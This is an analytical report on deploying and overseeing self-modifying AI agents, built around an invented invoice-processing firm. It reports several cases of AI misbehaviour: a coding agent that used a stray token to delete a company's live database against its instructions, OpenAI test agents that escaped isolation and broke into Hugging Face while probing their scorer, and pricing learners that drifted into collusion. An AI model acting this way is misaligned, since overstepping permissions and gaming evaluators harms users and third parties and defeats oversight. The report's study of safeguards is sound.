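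Hong (2026) describes a more direct test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which gave six models tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do in their jobs. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One small employer's tasks can't represent office work in general, and a model that falls short of an employee may still save that employee time. But outdated technology can't explain the result, which dates from late 2026 and concerns the strongest models available.

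### One agent or several?

A company could also divide a long process among several agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues, mostly at Google and MIT, tested when this helps. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work alone and the system combines their answers.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out the work and reviews what comes back.
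- In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task with each other.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator as well as direct discussion.

The researchers tested 180 combinations of design, model and task, using models from three families. Every design had the same tools and the same limit on computing, so a team couldn't perform better simply by doing more work.

On financial analysis, the centralised team scored 80.9 per cent higher than the single agent, a relative gain that would raise a score of 35 to about 63. Financial questions are easy to divide because one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. On web research, the decentralised team gained 9.2 per cent and the centralised team gained almost nothing. On a Minecraft planning task, where each step changes which steps are possible next, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than the single agent. Messages between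 the agents used part of a fixed budget, which left less for planning.

The study also measured error amplification, which was 17.2 for independent teams, in which agents don't check each other's work, and 4.4 for centralised teams, in which the coordinator catches some mistakes. These figures are better evidence that a coordinator limits errors than of how many tasks a company would lose. They can't be ratios of failed tasks, because the single agents failed too many tasks for 17 times as many failures to be possible.

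Newer models probably weaken the case for teams. Kim and colleagues found that coordination brought little or no benefit once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks, and single agents have improved a lot since 2025. But the threshold may have moved, and their statistical model explained only about half of the variation in performance. Many people now run several agents at once. By mid-October 2026 more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four running at the same time, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). However, agents that do separate jobs aren't a team in Kim and colleagues' sense, and heavy use doesn't show that four agents do one job better than one agent with the same budget.

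The invoice company can run 50 copies of its agent on 50 different invoices, since the copies don't need to communicate. Dividing the 12 steps of one invoice among 12 agents would be closer to the Minecraft task, because most steps depend on earlier ones.

### The AI laboratories as workplaces

AI companies record their staff's use of agents in unusual detail, and their staff have early access to the best models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

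The rates differ widely by type of task:

| Task at OpenAI | Agents succeed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 69 per cent of communication tasks and 58 per cent of analytical ones, but only 43 per cent of those that involved building research infrastructure.

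According to Infobae (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may reflect changes in what researchers choose to delegate. This could bias the trend in either direction. Researchers will raise the success rate if they learn which tasks suit an agent, even if the model stays the same, and lower it if they trust a better model with harder tasks.

A system that succeeds 46 per cent of the time can still be useful. A researcher who hands it a three-hour task saves about 1.4 hours on average, minus the time spent writing the request and checking the result. This saving depends on the researcher expecting failures and looking for them, and TechRadar reports that even work that seems complete can need substantial correction. The invoice company is in a worse position because a wrong payment looks much like a right one.

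OpenAI's researchers clearly value the tools. According to OpenAI's September report (OpenAI, 2026), the median researcher's daily use was worth more than $600 at list prices in mid-August. In October, the figure was $2,400. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. The trade was hypothetical and OpenAI pays for the agents, so the answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of output.

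People still decide what to work on. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers credited people with every central idea they named. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said an idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. One researcher told OpenAI that they had no confidence that the human advantage in ideas would last.

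Anthropic instead uses an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", which stood at 26 per cent in August 2026. Infobae explains that "leads" means the model can do most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, and that none of the measured tasks ran fully autonomously. The index can't be compared directly with OpenAI's success rates because it measures a share of the work, while they measure the chance of finishing a given task alone.

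### Is Anthropic improving its models faster?

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to find out whether AI assistance speeds up AI development. It reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Since October 2025, the models' scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If that share applies directly to the extra 0.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of it, and progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

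Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but the assessment's estimate based on the models their work produced was 1.9 times. This gap matters to anyone who plans to automate an office. The higher figure comes from informal polls and interviews about people's own work, and the polls may be wrong. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had earlier criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Even if employees' estimates are accurate, the gain in finished models would be smaller if each person's work has to wait for computing time or somebody's decision.

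The figure of 1.9 also has weaknesses. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states.

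Another possible explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is large-scale reasoning training. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and agents were too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's progress showed no such jump until late 2025, so it may be the same effect a year later. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but this wouldn't rule out a better training method. Both explanations can be partly right, and METR itself thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025 than they do now.

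METR also cautioned that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Most of the acceleration so far comes from researchers using the models as assistants.

### More activity, less extra output

Anthropic's code shows the same gap between activity and output. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the extra code might mean for research. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and a researcher's effective output more than doubled in every economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. In a survey by METR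 (2026), participants said that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with similar projects that hadn't. Development sped up sharply at first in the projects using Cursor, but the gain soon faded. Code complexity and warnings from code-checking tools rose and stayed high, and the researchers found that this slowed later development.

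Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If an agent speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes 40 per cent of an engineer's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.5 times as fast. Even instant coding would make the job just under 1.7 times as fast. The remaining work, such as agreeing on what to build and testing it, limits the gain. At OpenAI, the limit may be computing power, which the company said could increasingly determine how fast its researchers run experiments, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

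Most businesses haven't reached these bottlenecks yet. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms answering yes to the US Census Bureau's question about AI use rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. A firm can use AI without running agents, so the share with an agent that carries out a whole process is presumably much smaller.

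The invoice company can't increase its output the way a software firm can, because it receives 20,000 invoices a month however fast its agent works. Suppliers will also take just as long to answer a question about freight. The gain has to be fewer hours of clerks' time, fewer late payments or fewer wrong ones. If the agent's log grows from 240,000 steps a month to 400,000 while the number of invoices stays the same, the agent is probably doing some of the work twice.

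## How do errors spread between connected systems?

An error spreads when another system acts on it. For example, an invoice agent might misread an amount. If no clerk catches the mistake, the accounting system could schedule the payment, the bank could send the money and the supplier's software could mark the bill as settled, leaving three organisations with wrong records.

Errors spread further when an agent has more permissions than its task needs, when it acts faster than anyone can stop it, when many copies make the same mistake, or when other automated systems react to what it did. Two of the best-documented cases, at Knight Capital in 2012 and Amazon in 2025, involved ordinary software rather than learning AI. They are still informative because the damage came from the software's speed and its connections to other systems, and AI agents have both.

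### More permission than the task needs

According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS on 24 April 2026. PocketOS is a small company that provides booking and payment software to car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send a single deletion request, which took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he didn't know it could delete anything.

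By Saturday morning the error had reached car rental customers, who were arriving to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, but it didn't include the newest clients, whom the payment company Stripe was still billing.

Railway replied through an employee, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that Railway's API deleted the volume at once, with no way to undo it. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. On other points the two accounts differ:

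| Question | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Could the token have had less access? | No, every token has full access | Yes, Railway offered narrower tokens but didn't make the choice obvious |
| Did the backups go too? | Yes, because Railway keeps them in the same volume | They only looked unavailable, and Railway keeps other backups off-site |

The recovery supports Railway's account of the backups. Crane himself announced that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes him as saying that this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive stepped in. By then, more than 30 hours had passed since the deletion.

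Both may be partly right about the token. Most of the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists only work in certain places, such as one project. He mentions detailed permissions only for outside apps that connect through OAuth. A token limited to PocketOS's project might therefore still have been able to delete the company's database.

Railway had documented that deleting a volume through its API was immediate and permanent. An employee explained this in a support thread to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). After the PocketOS case, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay as deletions on its website (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

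Leib asked Cursor, which makes the agent, and Anthropic, which makes the model, for comment, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy, and it listed the rules it had broken. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because a model writes such an explanation after the event, and it may not describe what caused the action. It matters more that, by Crane's account, the agent's instructions already prohibited destructive commands that nobody had asked for. Those instructions didn't stop the deletion, but a token without permission to delete would have.

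### Faster than anyone can react

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost over $460 million from about 45 minutes of faulty trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out the causes in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function, unused since 2003, that did a similar job and relied on a counter to stop it once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter and didn't retest the old function. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the old function's on-off switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When orders with the switch on reached that server on 1 August, the old function started up and kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

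The software made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 per order and nearly 1,500 a second.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that identified the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff watched a huge position build up in one account. Their monitoring tool didn't display limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind as trading grew. The account had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. Knight ended up with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short.

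Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings, according to an SEC press release (2013). The findings are therefore the regulator's conclusions, and no court tested them.

No language-model agent makes 1,500 decisions a second, though a program it writes could. A slower system can still do as much harm if nobody checks it for long enough, because the damage depends on how many actions it takes before someone stops it. The invoice agent makes about 1,000 payments each working day, so if the company reviews them once a month, a bad rule can affect about 20,000 payments before anyone looks.

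Knight had also installed the new code on a few servers at a time over several days. This didn't expose the fault, because the trading programme that used the switch didn't begin until 1 August. A gradual release reveals only the faults that the system's work triggers during the release.

### Identical copies

While the faulty server was still trading, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This restored the old function on those servers, and the error spread from one server to all eight.

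Copies of an AI agent usually have the same model and instructions, and often the same memory. A bad instruction therefore reaches all of them at once, though not every copy will fail on every invoice it processes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the invoice company runs 50 copies of its agent, each handling 400 invoices a month. In any month, each copy has a 2 per cent chance of picking up a bad rule. On average that is one copy and 400 invoices, whether the copies learn separately or share their instructions. The difference is in how much the number of affected copies varies around that average. With N copies, a probability p for each and a correlation ρ between any two, the standard deviation is:

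√(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

| How the copies learn | Standard deviation, in invoices | Chance that some copy has a bad rule this month |
|---|---|---|
| Separately (ρ = 0) | About 400 | 64% |
| From one shared set of instructions (ρ = 1) | About 2,800 | 2% |

If the copies learn separately, small problems occur in nearly two months out of three. If they share their instructions, a problem occurs in only one month out of 50, but in that month a bad rule is applied to all 20,000 invoices. The company would have a 62 per cent chance of running the shared system for two years without a problem, so two trouble-free years would be weak evidence that the system is safe.

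Separate copies are also easier to check against each other. If one pays a freight charge that the others would query, comparing their decisions reveals the difference, whereas copies that share a bad rule will mostly agree. But separate copies don't share good rules either, so a clerk may have to make the same correction 50 times. Most companies will probably choose to let copies share what they learn for that reason.

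### Automated systems that react to one another

At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, customers could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a major Amazon database service, in the Northern Virginia region. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explained why in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

Other computers find DynamoDB through a directory entry that turns its name into network addresses. A program called the Planner keeps writing new plans for this entry. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to apply the latest plan, so that the directory stays current even if one copy fails. That night, two of the copies, here called A and B, collided:

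1. A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner wrote many newer plans, and B applied one of them.
3. A finally applied its own plan, which was now old, and overwrote B's.
4. B ran a routine clean-up of old plans and deleted the one that A had just applied. This removed every address from the entry.

With the active plan gone, no Enactor could apply another plan, and engineers had to repair the entry by hand. Each program had followed its rules, and Amazon had added the extra copies to make the service more reliable.

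Engineers restored the entry by 2:25 am, but the disruption lasted until 2:20 pm because other automated systems had reacted to it. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost its registrations with many of them. When it tried to renew them all, each renewal took so long that it expired and went back in the queue. Later, new machines went into service before their network settings had arrived, so automatic health checks alternately failed and passed. Each failure took equipment out of service, including some that was healthy, and engineers eventually switched off the automatic removal.

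At first, customers couldn't open support cases. Amazon had designed its support site to bypass a component if it failed to respond, but the component responded with invalid answers that locked customers out.

This account comes from Amazon, and outsiders can't check it against internal records. But it is detailed, and Amazon blames its own design, so I see little reason to doubt the sequence of events. Amazon disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix them. It also said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove when health checks fail.

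An invoice agent could pay the same invoice twice by relying on an outdated check. Suppose one copy of the agent checks that an invoice is unpaid, writes to the supplier about freight and waits two days for a reply. Meanwhile, the supplier sends the invoice again and another copy pays it. When the first copy gets its reply, it pays too without checking again. The accounting system can prevent this with the same check that stops duplicate payments after a lost reply.

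Amazon's programs followed the same rules every day, but if two connected systems can both revise their own instructions, they may work differently only days after engineers test them together.

### Systems that learn against each other

When two systems learn from each other's behaviour, they can settle into a harmful pattern without any fault in either. The best-known example is about prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers that compete on price over many rounds. Each seller used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a score for every price it could charge in every situation. A situation here means the prices in the previous round. After each round, the seller updates the score of the price it charged:

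new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score available next round)

The setting α controls how fast the seller learns, and δ controls how much future profit counts. The seller usually charges the price with the highest score but sometimes tries another at random.

The sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they didn't communicate and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. When one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while, then gradually returned to high ones. Calvano and colleagues got the same result with different numbers of sellers, unequal costs or demand, and several kinds of uncertainty.

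In an invented example, two sellers each earn £100 a round at a high price, and one that undercuts the other earns £150 in that round. Undercutting pays if the rival does nothing. But if the rival responds with two rounds of low prices, in which each seller earns £60, the undercutter makes £270 over three rounds instead of the £300 it would have made by keeping its price high. Sellers that remember the last round can learn from their profits alone that undercutting earns them less when the rival responds this way.

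Some evidence comes from real markets. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) describes research on German petrol stations that found prices rose in two-seller markets when both sellers used pricing algorithms. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites a finding that pricing software raised margins only in markets with more than one station. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand prediction alone should also have raised margins at stations with no rivals. But data on prices and margins can't show what the software had learned, or whether it punished price cuts.

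The simulation is limited evidence of how real businesses behave. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that there is little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices. It also describes a study in which collusion broke down when researchers moved the trained sellers from their training environment into a market. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), Q-learning sellers that try random prices often enough don't collude. *Learning to Charge More* describes research in which sellers priced competitively if they also worked out what they would have earned at prices they hadn't charged.

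Prices can also rise without any punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) discusses simple learners that reach high prices because they explore too little, but notes that these algorithms are deliberately poor. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds the same outcome in much simpler pricing systems, which estimate demand and then choose the most profitable price. Leaving out the rival's price is one way a faulty estimate can push prices up. If two sellers happen to raise prices in the same week, each loses few customers because the other has become more expensive too. An estimate that ignores the rival's price then makes customers seem more willing to pay extra than they are.

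This makes the problem hard to regulate. *The Illusion of Collusion* cites a recommendation to ban algorithms that base their prices on competitors' prices, but such a ban would not cover sellers whose models ignore competitors. Many countries prohibit only explicit agreements between competitors, according to *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), and these sellers make no such agreements.

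*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) cites an experiment in which pricing algorithms built on large language models, rather than Q-learning, also charged above-competitive prices. The invoice agent doesn't set prices, but its suppliers' billing software may learn from how it responds. If the agent has learned to pay extra charges below £50 without querying them, that software could learn to add a £45 charge to every bill.

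### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A METR investigation published in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent's idea could therefore reach the rest, so the 700 shouldn't be counted as independent failures.

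METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This interpretation is less certain than the break-in itself. If it is right, a scorer can distort agents' work and also lead them to break into other companies' systems.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't find until 20 July, a week after it ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July.

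### A wrong rule about bank details

Suppose the invoice company lets its agent update the supplier register instead of keeping the register out of its reach as a safeguard. When a supplier changes banks, a clerk phones to confirm, which delays payment. The improvement loop detects the delays, finds that nearly all the changes were genuine, and drafts a rule to accept new bank details whenever the order number and amount match. The rule passes its test on 500 old invoices because none of them was fraudulent, and the next morning all 50 copies of the agent have it.

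The loss then depends on how much money goes astray each day, how long the company takes to notice, and how much it can stop or get back:

loss = f × a × (d − h) × (1 − r)

Here f is the number of fraudulent invoices a day, a is their average amount and d is the number of working days until someone notices. The company holds each payment for h days before releasing it, and recovers a share r of the money it has released. If d is less than h, the loss is zero. With two fraudulent invoices a day averaging £4,000 and no money recovered, all invented figures, the losses are:

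| Working days until someone notices | Loss with no holding period | Loss if payments wait three days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £8,000 | £0 |
| 5 | £40,000 | £16,000 |
| 20 | £160,000 | £136,000 |

The three-day wait works like Railway's 48-hour delay, and it prevents the whole loss only if somebody notices before the money is released. That is difficult here because a real supplier may not complain until its bill is overdue. After release, r depends largely on whether the money is still in the fraudster's account, so r probably falls as d rises.

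The improvement loop is unlikely to find the error because it records fast payments, matching orders and no complaints, all of which count in favour of the rule. Comparing the copies wouldn't help either, since all 50 would have accepted the same bank details.

The table also leaves out part of the loss. Once the agent has put a fraudster's account in the register, payments for the supplier's genuine invoices go to that account too, including any that a clerk makes by hand. Restoring the old instructions stops the agent from accepting more false accounts but doesn't remove those already in the register. Someone has to find them by phoning every supplier whose details have changed, as the clerk did before the new rule.

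## How should changes the system makes to itself be approved and reversed?

A manager who approves a new instruction is deciding about every invoice it will affect, rather than the single invoice a clerk considers when approving a payment. The freight rule applies to about 300 invoices a month, and the rule about new bank details could have misdirected any supplier's money. A company may require a signature on large payments but not on the instructions its agent follows when handling them.

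The two decisions also need different evidence. The clerk can compare the invoice with the order, while the manager needs to know how the agent behaves on thousands of invoices with and without the new sentence. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes the manager's decision as a gate, which may consist of one or more of automatic checks, a person's approval and company policy.

### The version record and the proposal

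The company first needs an exact record of the version in use, because otherwise it can't tell what a change altered or what to restore. The record must cover more than the instructions. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that a release can also include the software environment, tools, permissions and approval policies. The invoice company would add the model version, the agent's memory and skills, and the test set. It should also mark each payment with the version that scheduled it, so it can find the affected payments if that version proves faulty.

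*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) describes a log that is hard to alter. Before a change goes live, the system writes an entry with the test result and digital fingerprints of the old and new versions. Each entry is linked to the one before it, so anyone who deletes or reorders entries breaks the chain. The log includes rejected changes. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that also stores the reasons for rejection, so a reviewer can recognise a bad idea when it is proposed again in different words.

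A proposal to change an invoice-processing agent's instructions should include the fault, the old and new wording, the evidence, and which invoices the agent will treat differently. For example, the rule "Accept new bank details when the order number and amount match" looks like a routine fix for delays, but the approver would have good reason to refuse it if the proposal also included the facts that the rule replaces a phone call and that none of the 500 test invoices was fraudulent.

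### Testing more than the fault

The new version then needs a test on cases the loop hasn't used, since reused cases can show improvements that aren't real. The test should cover what the change might break as well as what it should fix.

Akhtyamov measured the difference this makes in a simulation of a lender's screening agent, which flags or clears alerts. Partway through, a supervisor reinterprets a rule and the agent starts to flag too many alerts. Improvement loops then propose edits. Staff review every flagged alert but only 5 per cent of the cleared ones, so they see all the false alarms but few of the alerts the agent wrongly cleared.

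When the system accepted any edit that reduced the errors staff could see, it adopted 550 changes over 90 runs, and 309 of them increased the true error rate. In one group of ten runs, the final agent missed an average of 80 per cent of the cases it should have flagged. Its false-alarm rate was as low as a correctly updated agent's because it had largely stopped flagging cases.

The alternative was a gate that tested each edit on past cases with known answers. An edit passed only if it produced a statistically clear fall in the errors it was meant to fix and made no more than 0.5 per cent of previously correct decisions wrong. The gate accepted 144 of 7,449 proposals, none of which increased errors on a separate set of cases. One rejected edit would have removed 287 false alarms but made 864 of 6,696 correct decisions wrong.

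The lack of harmful changes is weaker evidence than it seems. The separate cases came from the same stream as the cases the gate used, so an edit that passed on one set would nearly always pass on the other. The simulation also searched randomly through a fixed list of edits instead of using a language model.

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of side effect with real models. The agents wrote new rules for themselves after failures, and a gate tested the rules by replaying earlier sessions. Of the 383 rules the gate rejected after replay, 211 had fixed the original failure but damaged something that used to work. Each test checked at most two cases for such damage, so it probably missed some. The researchers didn't run the same agents without the gate, so the experiment can't show how much the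 gate improved the agents' work.

An average can also hide unfair results. In an invented example, a change reduces the invoice agent's overall error rate from 1.0 to 0.9 per cent, or from 200 wrong invoices a month to 180, while errors on the 1,000 foreign-currency invoices rise from 20 to 50. The company would notice only if it broke the results down by currency, supplier size and similar groups. It should also rerun the cases that the agent must always refuse or pass to a person.

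Small losses can also add up. If each of 12 monthly changes spoils 0.5 per cent of correct decisions, each passes Akhtyamov's limit, but together they could spoil up to 6 per cent. *HarnessX* reports a case in which five similar edits in a row passed a strict check and the sixth caused a visible drop of 14 per cent. In one of Tayebati and colleagues' 16 comparisons, the agent began slightly ahead of an unmodified one and ended slightly behind it, as its active rules grew from about 13 to 70, even though each rule had passed the gate. The invoice company should therefore compare each new version with a fixed early version as well as with the last one.

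### Who may approve which change

If every change needs the same approval, managers will either spend their days on trivial wording or wave everything through. The invoice company could divide approvals like this:

| Change | Who approves it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Wording within fixed limits | Automatic tests, with the accounts manager auditing afterwards | Tests miss rare cases |
| New skills and stored lessons | The accounts manager, with a programmer if there is code | There may be too many to read |
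| New tools and permissions | The owner of the system that the agent will reach | The owner may take weeks |
| The evaluator | Internal audit or someone else outside the loop | A test that nobody updates goes out of date |

Automatic approval of wording changes makes sense because tests reveal effects that people rarely predict, as with Agrawal and colleagues' sentences about honey and dolphins. But the limits on automatic approval have to depend on what a sentence does. The rule about bank details is only one sentence, but it removes a safeguard, so it should be treated as a change to permissions.

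Skills and stored lessons deserve a person's attention because the agent may reuse them in situations that the test didn't include. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a person review any skill intended for a high-stakes field, such as finance, before it enters the permanent library. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Google's Gemini CLI never applies automatically extracted memories or skills without approval, while Anthropic's Claude Code writes memories for a project directly and lets the user inspect and edit them. To reduce the amount of review, the company could let a lesson about one supplier take effect automatically for that supplier and require approval before the agent applies it to others.

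New tools and permissions increase the damage that later mistakes can do. The accounts team benefits from faster payments, so it shouldn't be the only judge of whether the agent needs more access. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes AgentRiskBOM, a versioned document that lists an agent's permissions, tools, memory access and approval policies, so a reviewer can compare this month's list with last month's. The objection about delay is serious here, because staff who wait weeks for a permission may give the agent someone's password instead.

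A change to the evaluator affects every later approval. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) argues that such changes must be approved by an authority that the proposed update can't modify or replace. But people then have to keep the evaluator current. When Akhtyamov's gate used answers based on the old interpretation of the rule, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that contained exactly the correct repair. If the invoice company renegotiates who pays for freight, someone has to correct the answers in its test set before the loop can learn the new terms.

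### The cost of waiting

When approval is slow, a known fault stays in use for longer. In Akhtyamov's simulation, a correct manual repair arrived 2,000 cases after the rule changed. At medium difficulty, the wait caused 293 to 455 extra errors, depending on the kind of change, compared with 82 to 236 for the gated automatic loop. These figures show only how quickly errors build up before a repair. They don't show that automation beats an engineer, because the simulation assumed the length of the wait.

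A strict gate can also be slow to accept a correct repair. In the hardest setting, the automatic loop made 500 extra errors, against 408 with manual repair, because the gate kept rejecting the correct repair in half the runs. When Akhtyamov raised the limit on spoiled decisions from 0.5 to 1 per cent, the loop found the repair in all ten runs and adopted nothing harmful.

A company can avoid much of this cost by letting managers restrict the agent immediately, while still testing any change that gives it more freedom. If the agent is paying freight that the company doesn't owe, the manager can redirect all freight invoices to a clerk within minutes, while the company tests the permanent repair. At three minutes each, 300 invoices a month would take the clerk 15 hours, which is acceptable for a few weeks but not for a year.

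### A release to 5 per cent of invoices

Testing a change on old invoices can't show how suppliers will react to it, so the last test is a staged release. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* cites Ponduru's recommendation that a change go through replay of past work, an isolated environment, a small live trial and independent review before wider release, with criteria for reversing it.

Suppose the new version handles 5 per cent of the invoices, chosen at random, which is 1,000 a month. The old version gets 1 per cent of invoices wrong, and the company wants to know if the new one gets 2 per cent wrong. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm in either direction and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. The values 1.96 and 0.84 represent these two choices, and there are 19 comparison invoices for each trial invoice. A standard formula gives the number of trial invoices:

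n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99/19) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 1,580

At 1,000 invoices a month, this takes about seven weeks.

The formula is cautious because it sets the alarm threshold as if the error rate had already doubled, and a higher rate brings more chance variation. If the company already knows the old rate well, it can count errors instead. In a five-week trial of 1,140 invoices, it would expect about 11 errors if nothing had changed and 23 if the rate had doubled. An alarm set at 19 errors would sound about 2.4 per cent of the time if nothing had changed and about 81 per cent of the time if the rate had doubled.

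Both calculations assume that somebody finds every error. Checking 1,580 trial invoices at three minutes each would take 79 hours, and checking all 30,000 comparison invoices would take 1,500 hours. The company would have to rely on earlier audits for the old error rate or check only a sample.

### Getting an answer sooner

The fastest option is to run the new version alongside the old one on every incoming invoice, without letting it pay anyone or send email. Clerks then check only the invoices on which the versions disagree. Suppose only the new version is wrong on 1.2 per cent of invoices and only the old one is wrong on 0.2 per cent, which again doubles the error rate. A statistical test would need about 15 disagreements, which would appear within about 1,070 invoices, or roughly one working day. The test raises an alarm if the new version is wrong in at least 12 of them. But a day's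 invoices may include no month-end cases, and a version that can't write to suppliers never receives their replies.

Severe faults also show up quickly in a live trial. The new version handles about 50 invoices a day. At an error rate of 1 per cent, it would make four or more errors on fewer than two days in 1,000. If the rate had jumped to 20 per cent, the company would almost certainly see at least four errors on the first day. The company can set the system to return all work to the old version automatically if there are four errors in a day.

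Giving the trial 20 per cent of the invoices would shorten the seven weeks to about two. The number of extra wrong invoices would stay at 16 or 17, because detection depends on how many invoices the new version has handled. The smaller share still limits the damage from a severe fault and leaves time for evidence that arrives late, such as a supplier's complaint about an overdue bill.

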